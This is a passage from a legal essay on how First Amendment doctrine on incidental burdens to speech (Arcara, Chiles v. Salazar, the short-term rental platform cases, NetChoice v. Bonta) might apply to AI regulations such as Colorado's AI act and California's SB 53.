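Campbell thinks neither extreme works for such acts. Without any protection, the government could ban the sale of printing presses or computers. With full protection, people could challenge almost any law, because almost any restriction on action reduces the flow of information. He would instead examine the rule rather than the act. If a rule targets speech, or some step in producing speech, the First Amendment applies even to people whose conduct expresses nothing. If the rule is general, a person's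 expressive purposes do not matter.

In *Simon & Schuster* (1991), for example, the Supreme Court reviewed a New York law that made criminals give up the proceeds of books about their crimes. Receiving money is not expressive, but the law singled out money earned by speaking. The theory also explains why *Branzburg* fits poorly with later cases. Campbell writes that the Court often treated incidental burdens on speech as a First Amendment matter before the mid-1980s, and that it mostly stopped after *Arcara* without announcing the change.

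Under Campbell's theory, a ban on training AI models with books that criticize the police would receive First Amendment scrutiny, even though the computation itself is not expressive. A noise limit for data centers would not receive that scrutiny, even if it stopped the same training run. The theory might not cover publishing weights, because Campbell leaves aside acts that are expressive in themselves, such as delivering books. A court that saw weights as a kind of book could apply the First Amendment without his theory.

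Frontier safety laws are harder to classify than either rule, because they single out AI models but not any subject or opinion. A developer could compare them to a special tax on printing presses, which would target speech even though presses also print wallpaper. The state could answer that frontier models write software and design proteins as well as essays, and that the law regulates them for what they can do. That answer would be more convincing if the duties applied to every model above a certain level of computing power, rather than only to models that produce language.

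## When a law described as regulating conduct turns on what is said

A state that wants to keep an AI safety law out of First Amendment review will describe it as regulating what models can do. In a March 2026 case about a therapist, the Supreme Court gave that kind of description little weight.

### Colorado's therapy law

Kaley Chiles is a licensed mental-health counselor in Colorado. She only talks with her clients and does not prescribe medicine or use physical techniques. Some clients, including minors, are content with their sexual orientation or gender identity and want help with other problems. Others want to reduce same-sex attraction or feel more at ease with their bodies, and she tries to help them do that.

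A 2019 Colorado law bars licensed counselors from practicing "conversion therapy" on minors. It defines this as any practice or treatment that attempts to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity, including efforts to change behavior or reduce attraction. It expressly allows counselors to offer acceptance and support, and to assist someone undergoing gender transition. A counselor who breaks the law risks a fine, probation or the loss of her license.

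Chiles sued before the state had taken any action against her. She did not object to banning physical methods such as electric shocks, and she challenged the law only as it applied to her conversations. The trial court and the Tenth Circuit refused to block the law. They acknowledged that it limited what she could say, but they thought its main purpose was to define which treatments were permissible. They therefore concluded that it regulated professional conduct, burdened speech only incidentally, and needed to pass only rational-basis review.

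### Gorsuch's opinion for eight justices

In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to one. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that speech does not become conduct because a state calls it conduct, or because someone could also describe it as a "treatment" or a "therapeutic modality".

He accepted that the Colorado law might regulate conduct most of the time, but said a court has to ask whether it regulates speech in the case before it. His main example was Paul Cohen, whom California had prosecuted for disturbing the peace because he wore a jacket with a vulgar slogan against the draft in a courthouse corridor. People usually disturb the peace through conduct such as brawling, but Cohen had only displayed words, so in 1971 the Court treated his prosecution as punishment for speech. It reasoned similarly about expert advice to terrorist groups in *Holder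 v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010).

The Colorado law also favored one viewpoint. Chiles could help a gay teenager accept his orientation but could not help him try to change it, even if he asked her to. Gorsuch called this viewpoint discrimination, the kind of speech regulation that courts tolerate least.

Colorado's fallback was that any restriction on speech was incidental to its regulation of treatment. Gorsuch replied that by this logic a state could reclassify teaching or protesting, since both are activities too. He said that the Court's cases on incidental burdens do not depend on whether a law mostly addresses conduct. They ask whether either of two things is true:

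- The law restricts speech only because the speech is integral to some separate unlawful conduct. An offer to sell contraband is an example.
- The law restricts expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to its message. Gorsuch borrowed an example from *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a ban on outdoor fires that happens to cover flag burning.

Neither described the therapy law. Colorado objected to the advice itself. The clients could lawfully try to change their behavior or attractions, and the state conceded that an unlicensed life coach could lawfully give them the same advice.

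Colorado also argued that states had always regulated substandard care, including care given in words. Gorsuch found the historical examples too different. Licensing laws traditionally set qualifications rather than dictating opinions, and the first state bill to license counselors apparently dates only from 1976. Informed-consent laws require doctors to speak, but in connection with a physical procedure that would be an assault without consent. Malpractice suits require proof that the patient was injured. He also pointed out that psychiatrists once classified homosexuality as a mental disorder. Under Colorado's theory, a state could have barred counselors from affirming gay clients at that time, and courts would probably have upheld the ban.

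The holding is narrow and leaves the ban on physical methods in place. The law firm Haynes Boone's *Supreme Court Holds Strict Scrutiny Applies to Colorado Conversion Therapy Law* (2026) notes that the case went back to the Tenth Circuit, which must now apply strict scrutiny to the law as it affects Chiles.

### Kagan's reservation and Jackson's dissent

Justice Elena Kagan joined the opinion but wrote separately, with Justice Sonia Sotomayor, about laws that regulate a subject without favoring a side. Such laws are content-based, but Kagan pointed out that the Court has often not applied strict scrutiny when it saw no real danger that the government was suppressing ideas. She thought this might be true of many rules on what doctors and counselors say, since medical care usually involves talking and rules about that care will refer to what the practitioner says.

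A rule barring a model from explaining how to culture a dangerous pathogen depends on content, but it does not favor one opinion over another. If a court decided that such a rule regulates speech, the state could use Kagan's reasoning to argue for a standard milder than strict scrutiny.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the lone dissenter, agreed that the law restricted Chiles's speech but focused on why it did so. She reasoned that if a state sets out to regulate medical treatment and a practitioner delivers that treatment in words, the restriction on those words is incidental in the ordinary sense. She saw no reason to protect harmful care because it comes "via speech instead of scalpel". Chiles could still praise conversion therapy in public, attack the law, and tell clients what she thought of it.

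Jackson also doubted that medical rules could be viewpoint-neutral. For example, a standard of care that stops a dietician from telling an anorexic patient to eat less favors one view of what the patient should do. She feared that after *Chiles*, states might be unable to discipline therapists who treat patients only by talking.

That worry is serious. Gorsuch answers that malpractice suits require proof of injury, but this only partly addresses the worry, because licensing boards exist to act before anyone gets hurt. Her test, however, relies heavily on the state's account of its own objective. She tried to guard against abuse by treating a law that departs sharply from medical consensus as a possible pretext for suppressing speech, which resembles O'Connor's warning in *Arcara*. A court can compare a therapy ban with the views of the medical profession, but AI safety has no comparably settled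 standard of care, so the safeguard would be weaker there.

### What *Chiles* leaves of the rule on incidental burdens

Gorsuch did not cite *Arcara*, and nothing in his opinion contradicts it. Both of his questions apply only when the state has restricted speech or expressive conduct. In *Arcara* the state had acted against prostitution, which was neither, so the questions did not arise.

But after *Chiles*, a state can no longer answer an as-applied challenge by pointing out that most of a law's applications concern conduct, though that argument may still defeat a facial challenge. If a state used a statute that mostly governs server rooms to punish a developer for its chatbot's answers, the state would still need a First Amendment justification, assuming a court treated those answers as protected speech.

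Gorsuch also said only that laws in his two categories avoid strict scrutiny, not that they avoid all scrutiny. A person who burned a flag in violation of Gorsuch's hypothetical fire ban could still ask a court to apply the O'Brien test.

### Prices and price tags

A law can look like economic regulation and still be about speech. New York barred sellers from adding a surcharge for credit card payments but let them give a discount for cash. The Regulatory Review's *New York Law Regulates Business Owners' Speech* (2017) compares two stores. One puts $10.30 on the price tag and charges cash customers $10.00. The other puts $10.00 on the tag and charges credit card customers $10.30. Cash customers pay the same at both stores, as do credit card customers, but only the first store complies with the law.

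Five businesses challenged a law that barred them from posting a cash price with an added charge for cards. The federal appeals court held that the law regulated conduct because it governed the relationship between two prices. The Supreme Court disagreed without dissent in *Expressions Hair Design v. Schneiderman* (2017). According to Justia's summary of the ruling, the law regulated only how merchants communicated their prices, not how much they could collect.

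New York's law faced First Amendment review because it regulated how merchants described their prices and left the prices alone. If the state had instead capped the price of a haircut at $10, salons would have had to change their signs, but the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts's explanation that the cap's effect on speech would be "only incidental to its primary effect on conduct". The Volokh Conspiracy adds that a law requiring equal prices for cash and credit would also be constitutional. So the state could have restricted the merchants' pricing far more severely without raising a First Amendment question.

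The Court sent the case back for the appeals court to decide whether the law was valid as a regulation of speech, rather than striking the law down itself.

### Age checks in Texas

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court called a Texas law's burden on speech incidental but still made the state justify it. The Fifth Circuit had applied rational-basis review. The law requires commercial websites to verify that visitors are adults if more than a third of their material is sexual content harmful to minors. Adults, but not minors, have a First Amendment right to see most of that content.

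The Supreme Court upheld the law six to three but held that rational-basis review was too weak. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that because Texas may keep this material from minors, it may also ask for proof of age, so the burden on adults was incidental to a legitimate restriction. He applied intermediate scrutiny because the burden still fell on speech that adults have a right to receive. Kagan, dissenting with Sotomayor and Jackson, would have applied strict scrutiny.

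The word "incidental" therefore doesn't settle which test applies. The Supreme Court applied no First Amendment scrutiny to the one-year closure that the bookstore in *Arcara* faced, but it applied intermediate scrutiny to Texas's requirement that adults show identification, a much smaller burden. The size of the burden can't explain the difference. A better explanation is that Texas regulated access to speech, whereas New York regulated prostitution that took place at a bookstore.

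### A working question

These cases suggest asking of any law that a state describes as regulating conduct whether the state can prove a violation without examining what anyone communicated.

In *Arcara*, the state could prove the violation without opening a book, because a deputy sheriff had seen the sexual acts. New York could not prove an illegal surcharge from the amounts a store collected, because a store offering a lawful cash discount could collect the same amounts. Someone would have had to read the price tag. Colorado could not discipline Chiles without learning what she had told a client. Texas has to look at a website's content to know whether its age-check rule applies.

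Asking whether a law turns on what is said is similar to what courts already do when they decide whether a law is content-based. But the question works only as a first screen, and it can wrongly flag or clear a law.

A law can face First Amendment review even if officials can prove a violation without considering what was said. Officials could prove that O'Brien burned his draft card without considering his message, but the Court still reviewed the law because it assumed that the burning was expressive. Minnesota could collect its ink tax without reading a newspaper, but the Court reviewed the tax because it singled out the press. A law can also survive when proving a violation depends on what was said. Dan Cohen won his case even though he had to show that the newspapers printed his name. In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), the Court treated a sign ordinance as content-neutral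 even though an official had to read a sign to know whether it advertised something located elsewhere.

Whether a law turns on what is said also depends on what the state must prove, not on what evidence it uses. A racist job advertisement may help prove that an employer discriminated, but the state could prove the same violation from hiring records, so the ban on discrimination remains a rule about hiring.

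### xAI's suit against Colorado

xAI's April 2026 suit is a harder test, because Colorado's AI law took its central idea from antidiscrimination law and applied it to systems that may produce text. The 2024 statute, SB 24-205, covered "high-risk" systems, those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing or health care. Developers had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination", defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on traits such as race, age or disability. The definition excluded uses that widened an applicant pool to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Each violation could cost $20,000.

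xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that building Grok is expressive and that the law regulates content. Colorado imposed a duty only when a model's output bore on certain subjects, such as employment and credit, and not when it concerned protein folding or computer code. The attorney general would have to examine what Grok said to decide whether xAI had broken the law. As an example of how compliance would change Grok, the company cites researchers' proposal to add "she worked as an engineer" to a dataset that contains "he worked as an engineer". xAI also calls the diversity exemption viewpoint discrimination because it permits differential treatment that Colorado favors.

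Colorado has not yet answered these arguments in court. Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act* quotes the National Association of Attorneys General, which said the law affected predictive systems that make decisions, not content generators such as ChatGPT. The statute's text does not support that distinction, which would otherwise be a good defense. It covered "any use" of an AI system to generate "any content" that served as a basis for an important decision. xAI says personnel managers can use Grok to screen résumés and mortgage brokers can use it to process documents. Its consumer terms forbid high-stakes automated decisions, but its business terms do not expressly do so.

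The state could make a stronger argument by comparing its law to the ban on discriminatory hiring that the Court discussed in *FAIR*. On this view, Colorado was concerned with who got the loan, whatever the software produced. A person could discuss mortgages with Grok without triggering the law, because the duty arose from using the output to decide someone else's application. This makes xAI's point about subject matter less convincing.

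The answer to the working question depends on the system. Suppose a bank lets software approve or reject loans. The attorney general could show a disparity by comparing the results for similar applicants of different races, without reading any text. Suppose instead that Grok summarizes résumés and a manager decides whom to interview. To show that Grok contributed to a disparity, the state would probably have to read the summaries and argue that they described some candidates unfairly. The duty of care makes this harder still for Colorado, because xAI reads it as applying whether or not discrimination occurs. On that reading, the state would have to show that xAI took too few precautions, and for a language model those are largely precautions about what it will say.

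After *Chiles*, Colorado could not defend the law's application to the résumé summaries by pointing to the loan software. But xAI's claim of viewpoint discrimination is weaker than Chiles's. The therapy law let a counselor express one view and forbade the opposite one. The AI law exempted a practice, recruiting from a wider pool, that an employer can adopt without saying anything about diversity.

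A court may never decide these points about the 2024 law, because Colorado repealed it before it took effect. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports that SB 26-189 replaced it on May 14, 2026, with compliance due from January 1, 2027. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) says the new law shifts attention from the technology to the real-world outcomes that AI systems produce. The more it does so, the easier it will be for Colorado to prove a violation from decisions alone.

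The lawsuit continues, though slowly. An April 27 order (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *xAI v. Weiser*) covers both the old law and its replacement. It bars the attorney general from pursuing any violation that occurs before the court rules on a preliminary injunction or within 14 days after the ruling. xAI must request the injunction and, if necessary, amend its complaint within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules. The state scheduled a hearing on its proposed rules for October 26 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). As of mid-November, the docket showed neither a request for an injunction nor an answer from Colorado.

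## Short-term rental platforms: HomeAway and Airbnb

Airbnb and HomeAway run websites where owners advertise homes and travelers book them. The owners write the listings, so most of what a visitor sees is published speech. When cities began penalizing the companies for handling illegal rentals, the companies argued that the cities were really regulating the listings. Courts in California and Massachusetts applied *Arcara* and rejected this argument because the penalties were for bookings.

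The companies also relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute that bars states and cities from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of content someone else provided. The same opinions usually discuss this defense and the First Amendment defense, but the two are separate. A local law that conflicts with Section 230 is unenforceable however good the city's reasons are. Under *Arcara*, the court asks whether the law penalizes expressive conduct or singles out speakers.

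### San Francisco's two ordinances

San Francisco effectively banned short-term tourist rentals from 1981 to 2014. It then let permanent residents rent out their homes if they registered with the city, but by March 2016 only 1,647 of the 7,046 hosts on Airbnb had registered.

In June 2016 the city passed an ordinance under which a platform risked criminal and civil liability if it published a listing for an unregistered home. Platforms would therefore have had to check every listing before publishing it. Airbnb sued, calling the law a "content-based restriction on advertising rental listings, which is speech".

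In August, the city replaced the ordinance with one that made it a misdemeanor to collect a fee for reservation or payment services for an unregistered home. The maximum penalty was a $1,000 fine and six months in jail. The new version put no limits on publishing, so Airbnb could still publish any listing and charge for doing so. But it had always posted listings for free and made its money from a percentage of each rental.

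The companies called the August ordinance a speech restriction in disguise. They said that to avoid prosecution they would have to screen listings and remove those for unregistered homes, as the June ordinance had required.

Judge James Donato of the Northern District of California rejected this argument in *Airbnb, Inc. v. City & County of San Francisco* (2016). He found that a booking is a business transaction with no significant expressive element. The ordinance also did not single out speakers, since it covered anyone who took a booking fee, online or offline. He thought the "disguise" argument showed only that a law affecting conduct will often affect speech too, which *Arcara* had already held is not enough to trigger First Amendment review.

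Donato added that the ordinance would survive even if it did restrict speech, because a listing proposes a commercial transaction and the First Amendment does not protect offers to make illegal deals. The companies agreed that renting out an unregistered home was illegal. Their other objection was to filing a monthly declaration of compliance and keeping records of bookings. Donato briefly dismissed it because the paperwork concerned only business transactions.

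On Section 230, he held that the ordinance did not treat the companies as publishers, because they could comply without changing or removing any listing. For example, they could tell users that they would book only registered homes, or they could charge for listings instead of bookings.

San Francisco still could not enforce the ordinance right away because it had not given platforms a reliable way to check whether a home was registered. On November 18, the Northern District of California issued a temporary restraining order. The companies later settled and agreed to comply with an amended ordinance.

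### Santa Monica's four duties

Santa Monica banned most home rentals of 30 days or less, except by licensed residents who stayed in the home with their guests. Its 2015 ordinance forbade platforms to advertise or facilitate illegal rentals. In January 2017, after San Francisco's success in court, it dropped the advertising ban and gave platforms four duties:

1. Collect the city's tax on short stays and pass it on.
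2. Regularly give the city certain information about listings and bookings.
3. Refuse to complete a booking for any property missing from the city's registry of licensed homes.
4. Refuse fees for services connected with an illegal rental.

The city would presume that a platform meeting all four was obeying the law. A violation could bring a $500 fine and six months in jail.

In *HomeAway.com v. City of Santa Monica* (2019), a unanimous Ninth Circuit panel upheld the dismissal of the companies' lawsuit. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen's opinion began with *Arcara*'s exception for expressive conduct. She compared the conduct at issue, completing bookings for unlawful rentals, to the franchise agreements in *International Franchise Association v. Seattle*, business dealings that the court had earlier found not expressive. She looked at the ordinance's inevitable effect and its stated purpose of preserving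 housing to decide what it regulated. She noted that courts may rarely look beyond a law's text for the legislature's motives, which makes it hard for a company to challenge a law based on its history, even when, as here, an earlier version had mentioned advertising.

On the exception for laws that single out speakers, Nguyen pointed to Craigslist, which advertised the same properties but was not covered by the ordinance because it did not process bookings. Craigslist's exemption alone does not settle the question, since small newspapers were exempt from Minnesota's ink tax and the Supreme Court still found that the tax singled out the press. But Craigslist published listings just as Airbnb did and lacked only the booking service, which suggests that the city was targeting bookings.

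The companies' most practical objection was that they could not run "a website chock-full of un-bookable listings". Nguyen accepted that they would take the listings down, but replied that the ordinance did not require this, even if removal was their "most practical compliance option". She added that excusing them for this reason could exempt internet companies from most local regulation.

That reply appears in her discussion of Section 230, so a state that cites it as a First Amendment holding overstates it. Her shorter First Amendment answer was that the ordinance let the companies decide how to comply, that checking bookings was an incidental burden, and that the First Amendment does not protect advertisements for illegal rentals in any case.

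The companies also worried that they would end up removing lawful listings, and cited *Smith v. California*, the Los Angeles bookseller case. Nguyen answered that even if they removed some, the public could find others on sites such as Craigslist. This part of her opinion relies on the public having substitutes, while neither of *Arcara*'s exceptions does. A frontier developer could try to distinguish this reasoning by showing that no other model offers what its own does.

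Nguyen's First Amendment analysis dealt only with bookings. She did not consider whether requiring platforms to hand over listing information compelled speech, so *HomeAway* gives little support to a state defending a reporting duty.

### Which Boston provisions survived

Airbnb challenged all three provisions of Boston's 2018 ordinance that applied to booking agents. In *Airbnb, Inc. v. City of Boston* (D. Mass. 2019), Judge Leo Sorokin reached a different result on each.

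The first was a $300 fine for accepting a fee to book an ineligible home. Sorokin let it stand under both the First Amendment and Section 230, largely for the reasons the California courts had given. An Airbnb executive had sworn that the fine would force the company to redesign its platform. Sorokin replied that a company's testimony cannot settle what a law requires, because that is a legal question. Airbnb could instead warn hosts that it would make them cover any fine, as its terms of service already allowed. He also noted that Airbnb had set up a separate company to process payments, which suggested that it too saw publishing and booking as different activities.

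The second provision required platforms to sign agreements to remove illegal listings or stop doing business in Boston. Sorokin blocked it under Section 230 after the city conceded that the provision threatened platforms with liability for publishing other people's content. He did not rule on the First Amendment question.

The third required a monthly report on each listing. Airbnb challenged it mainly under the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, rather than the First. Sorokin allowed the city to require Airbnb to report a home's location, as far as the listing disclosed it, and whether the host was offering a room or the whole home. He blocked the requirement to report how many nights each home was occupied, because Airbnb kept that information private.

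So only the ruling on the fine applied *Arcara*. The Boston Bar Association's *Boston's Victory Against Airbnb Poses Risks to Internet Economy* objects that the fine was presumably meant to make platforms police their sites, and that upholding it weakens Section 230. Boston probably did hope platforms would police their sites, but a law can encourage a company to remove listings without punishing it for leaving them up.

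### Advertisements and bookings in New Orleans

New Orleans regulated both advertisements and bookings, and the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana, treated them differently. The city allowed only one home per advertisement, required details such as the permit number and the number of guest bedrooms, and banned advertisements for homes without permits. In *Hignell-Stark v. City of New Orleans* (October 2025), the court held that the city's advertising rules violated the First Amendment by unduly restricting speech.

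Ten months later, the Fifth Circuit upheld a ban on collecting fees for booking unlicensed homes in *Bodin v. New Orleans City* (2026). It also upheld a duty to check each home's license through a city database before a booking and at least every 30 days afterward. Airbnb said its only option was to delete or change illegal listings, but the court called doing so a matter of business judgment, not a legal duty.

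*Bodin* is mostly about Section 230. Williams reports in *City of New Orleans Scores Decisive Victory Against Short-Term Rental Operators* that Airbnb had also made a First Amendment claim. The Fifth Circuit disposed of the remaining claims in a footnote without giving reasons, so other courts will learn little from it about *Arcara*.

### Looking for the transaction that triggers the penalty

The courts that applied *Arcara* to rental platforms first identified what the company could be punished for, which was taking a booking or charging a fee for it. They then asked whether that conduct was expressive and whether the law singled out speakers. They answered no to both, so they treated any decision by the company to remove listings as a side effect of the law.

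San Francisco's change to its ordinance between June and August 2016 made a difference to speech. It can look like a drafting trick, because the city still wanted fewer illegal rentals and the practical effect on hosts may have been much the same. But under the August ordinance, a host could still advertise an unregistered home, Airbnb could publish the advertisement, and travelers could read it. The booking was also closer to the harm that worried the city, since illegal stays used up housing and advertisements alone did not.

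The method would be dangerous if any payment counted as a nonexpressive transaction. A city that disliked a magazine could fine anyone who sold a copy without regulating the articles themselves. In the San Francisco case, the companies cited *Simon & Schuster*, which concerned criminals' income from books. Donato distinguished it because New York had singled out income from expressive activity, whereas Airbnb earned its fees by arranging places to stay. The method therefore works only if the customer is paying for something other than speech.

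### A written policy in Seattle

In March 2026, the Ninth Circuit relied on *HomeAway* to uphold a Seattle requirement that app companies give delivery workers a written policy on account deactivation. The policy must be reasonably related to safe and efficient operations. Seattle also forbids the companies to deactivate workers' accounts without good reason. Uber and Instacart challenged the written policy requirement as compelled speech.

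In *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. City of Seattle* (2026), the Ninth Circuit majority held that the ordinance regulated deactivations, which are not expressive, and that the written policy was incidental to that regulation. It compared the ordinance to workplace safety laws, which require companies to meet minimum standards and tell employees about them. The companies remained free to criticize the rules, even in the same message to workers. The majority added that the requirement would also be valid as a regulation of commercial speech.

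Judge Mark Bennett dissented from this part of the ruling. He argued that the duty to write a policy was separate from the ban on unwarranted deactivations. A city agency could fine companies over their policies from January 2025 but could not enforce the ban until June 2027. The majority responded that workers could already sue over any violation, and that the delay only showed that the city cared more about compliance than punishment. Bennett's argument is stronger, because for more than two years the agency could fine a company over its written policy but not for wrongly deactivating a worker.

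*Uber* binds federal trial courts in California, so the state will want to cite it in defense of SB 53's framework requirement. But Seattle's ban on unwarranted deactivations does not depend on any policy a company writes. SB 53 has no comparable rule on how to protect a model that is independent of the developer's own framework, which makes it harder to call the framework incidental. The majority also stressed that Uber had to address only its own workers, whereas a developer must publish its framework publicly.

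### When the product is text or code

The rental cases apply easily to an AI system that acts for its user. If an AI agent books an unregistered apartment in Santa Monica and its developer takes a fee, the city could penalize the booking as it would one made through Airbnb, regardless of what the agent wrote while making it.

A chatbot subscription is different because the customer is paying for text. If a state made it a crime to charge for access to an unlicensed model, the law would therefore be closer to *Simon & Schuster* than to *HomeAway*, even though the penalty would depend on a payment, as in San Francisco, and the developer could still give its answers away. Calling the subscription a commercial service would not resolve the issue. Kaley Chiles also sold a service, and in her case the Supreme Court warned that the First Amendment "is no word game", as quoted in Law360's *How Litigants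 Are Testing Conversion Therapy Ruling's Scope*. The state would have a better argument that a model's answers are not protected speech at all, a question courts have not settled.

The courts' point that the platforms could choose how to comply also depends on the product. Airbnb could obey the booking rules and leave every listing up. A developer whose model must not explain how to make a nerve agent can comply only by changing what the model says or withholding the model from users, so the law restricts the text directly rather than as a side effect. A rule about where a company stores its model's weights is closer to the booking rules, since the company can follow it without changing the model's answers.

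A penalty involving computer code can depend on how the code was used or on the code itself. If an agent writes a program and uses it to break into a hospital's network, a state can punish the break-in and prove it from the network's records. If the state instead punishes the developer because its model wrote the program, the penalty depends on the text the model produced. The state would then have to argue that the program is a tool and not an expression of ideas, and the rental cases do not help it make that argument.

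Donato's fallback argument would not help the state much either. He could uphold the San Francisco ordinance even as a speech restriction because the listings offered illegal rentals, but most chatbot answers do not propose a transaction. But developers may struggle to use Section 230 as a defense, because it covers information provided by "another" party and their own models generate the text.

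## NetChoice v. Bonta and mandated risk assessments

Instead of penalizing a company for its product's content, a state can require the company to study the product's risks and write down what it finds. California tried this with websites and apps that children use. The Ninth Circuit held that the written assessment was speech and that the state probably could not justify requiring it.

### The assessment in California's design code

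California's legislature unanimously passed the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022. The law covers businesses that provide online services people under 18 are likely to use, and much of it concerns personal data. For example, it limits the collection of children's precise locations and requires default settings that protect their privacy.

The law's most important duty was the data protection impact assessment. Before offering a new service, product or feature that children were likely to use, a business had to identify any risk of "material detriment to children" from its data management practices. The law listed eight questions to consider. Four were about whether the design could expose children to harmful or "potentially harmful" content, contacts or conduct. The others were about algorithms, targeted advertising, features that keep children using the product, and the collection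 of sensitive personal information.

The business then had to document the risks and write a timed plan to reduce or eliminate them before any child used the product. If the attorney general asked in writing, the business had to hand over a list of its assessments or the assessments themselves, which remained confidential. Violating the design code could cost $2,500 per affected child, or $7,500 if the violation was intentional. A business that substantially complied with the assessment duties got 90 days to fix other violations before the attorney general could sue.

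NetChoice, the trade association that had challenged the Florida and Texas laws in *Moody*, sued in December 2022. Judge Beth Labson Freeman, a federal trial judge in Northern California, blocked the whole law before it took effect, and California appealed.

### California's conduct defense

California argued that the assessment was incidental to its regulation of data collection. The state said the assessment encouraged companies to think ahead about how they handled children's data and did not make them express any message.

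The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024). Judge Milan Smith distinguished the case from *FAIR*, in which a law school's emails about a recruiter's visit were incidental to a duty to admit the recruiter. The assessment provision, by contrast, mainly made companies produce a document. Other parts of the design code might regulate only conduct, but Smith wrote that a state can't protect a provision from challenge by "bundling it with other, separate provisions" that raise no First Amendment question.

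Keeping the assessments confidential did not help California either. Compelled speech can raise a First Amendment question even if only the government reads it, as the Supreme Court had recognized in a 2021 case about California's requirement that charities report their major donors. Confidentiality might make it easier to justify requiring an AI developer to report test results to a state office, but it would not turn the report into conduct.

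*Moody* requires a court to survey a law's applications before striking it down on its face. The panel could do that easily here because the assessment raised the same issue for every business. Even a company that found no risk had to consider whether its product might show children something harmful.

### Companies as censors

California also said that the duty to reduce risks referred only to data management practices, not to content. But the law defined those practices through the eight questions, several of which were about harmful content or served as proxies for it.

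Smith used the state's own example against it. In that example, a student researches eating disorders for a school project, and a website that profiles its users then shows the student more material on the subject. Smith pointed out that the company could not call this a risk without deciding which material was harmful, or reduce the risk without deciding what to block.

He concluded that the law turned businesses into "censors for the State", which was a separate reason to apply the First Amendment. He compared it to a Dallas ordinance, reviewed by the Supreme Court in 1968, that required movie theaters to tell the city whether their films were suitable for children.

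The law's censorship problem is more serious than the compelled opinion. If companies had only had to report what they thought was harmful, they could have left their websites unchanged. But they also had to act on their answers, so they might have removed other people's lawful posts without any official having to name a post or defend its removal.

### Strict scrutiny and the alternatives

Freeman had assumed for the sake of argument that the milder test for commercial speech applied. Smith applied strict scrutiny because the assessments were not advertisements, companies had no clear economic reason to write them, and the assessments required companies to give opinions on "highly controversial issues of public concern". He contrasted them with the purely factual reports required by a California privacy regulation, under which companies holding data on at least ten million consumers must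 report figures such as how many people asked to have their data deleted.

Smith assumed that California had a compelling interest in protecting children from material such as videos promoting self-harm. But he found that the state could have restricted less speech by encouraging companies to offer voluntary filters, teaching parents and children to use them, and enforcing existing criminal laws. The assessment also covered far too much. The American Civil Liberties Union had warned that "potentially harmful" content could include mental health forums, news about school shootings, and a teenager's post about a death in the family.

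California's other reason for the law was to learn how companies used children's data, which filters and parental education would not reveal. For that purpose, Smith suggested a disclosure rule that defined data practices and product designs without referring to harmful content. He did not decide whether an assessment limited to addictive features and sensitive data would be constitutional.

He did not condemn risk reports in general either. Making businesses disclose "certain types of risks potentially created by their services might not create a problem", he wrote. He objected because California had asked about the risk that children would see disfavored speech. A state defending an AI law will want to quote him, but he wrote only that a state might be allowed to require a report on other risks, not that such a report would be conduct.

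### What the March 2026 ruling revived

The Ninth Circuit sent most of the case back to Judge Freeman in 2024, and she blocked the whole law again. She reasoned that a business cannot tell whether children are likely to use its service without considering the service's content, so every duty in the law depended on content.

The same three appeals judges disagreed on March 12, 2026, in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026). Smith, again writing for the panel, noted that a business can learn from audience data, without looking at any content, that many children use its service. The law might cover ride-sharing and payment apps, but NetChoice had focused on companies that publish content. Smith quoted *Arcara*'s two exceptions as the threshold question in a First Amendment challenge, but found too little evidence to answer it for most of the law.

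The ruling had different effects on different parts of the design code:

- The assessment remains blocked, as it has been since the first appeal. So do the mitigation plan, the duty to give assessments to the attorney general, and the 90-day grace period. The second appeal did not concern the assessment.
- Four limits on the use of children's personal data also remain blocked, along with a ban on manipulating children through "dark patterns", interface designs that undermine a user's choices. The court found these rules too vague and did not decide whether they violated the right to free speech.
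- The court lifted the injunction against the duty to estimate users' ages, which a business can avoid by giving every user the protections meant for children.
- It also lifted the injunction that had blocked the rest of the law as a whole, including the rules on default privacy settings and location data.

NetChoice can challenge the revived provisions again with better evidence, because the court did not hold that they were constitutional. Freeman must also reconsider whether the rest of the law can stand without the grace period.

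The rules on data use show that a state can avoid First Amendment review and still lose because its law is vague. These rules look more like regulations of conduct than the assessment requirement does, and Freeman herself had thought that NetChoice's facial First Amendment challenge to them would probably fail. But they forbade uses of data that were "materially detrimental" to a child's well-being, and a company had no way to know whether that included lost sleep or hurt feelings.

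The design code requires businesses to enforce their published terms, policies and community standards, a duty that closely resembles SB 53's requirement that developers follow their own safety frameworks. Freeman held in 2023 that the design code's provision regulated speech because she thought it was essentially about content moderation. In 2024, Smith replied that the provision does not necessarily affect protected speech in most of its applications. California can use that reply to defend SB 53, since a published promise about server security has nothing to do with moderating content.

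It is unclear whether that provision is still blocked. Freeman blocked it again in her second order. The court wrote in a footnote to its 2026 opinion that the provision was not at issue in the appeal, but its closing order lifts her whole injunction except the parts blocking the rules on data use and dark patterns.

### How SB 53's frameworks differ

The design code's risk assessments covered content that might upset or harm a child, while SB 53 covers catastrophic risks. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes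 the control of its developer or user.

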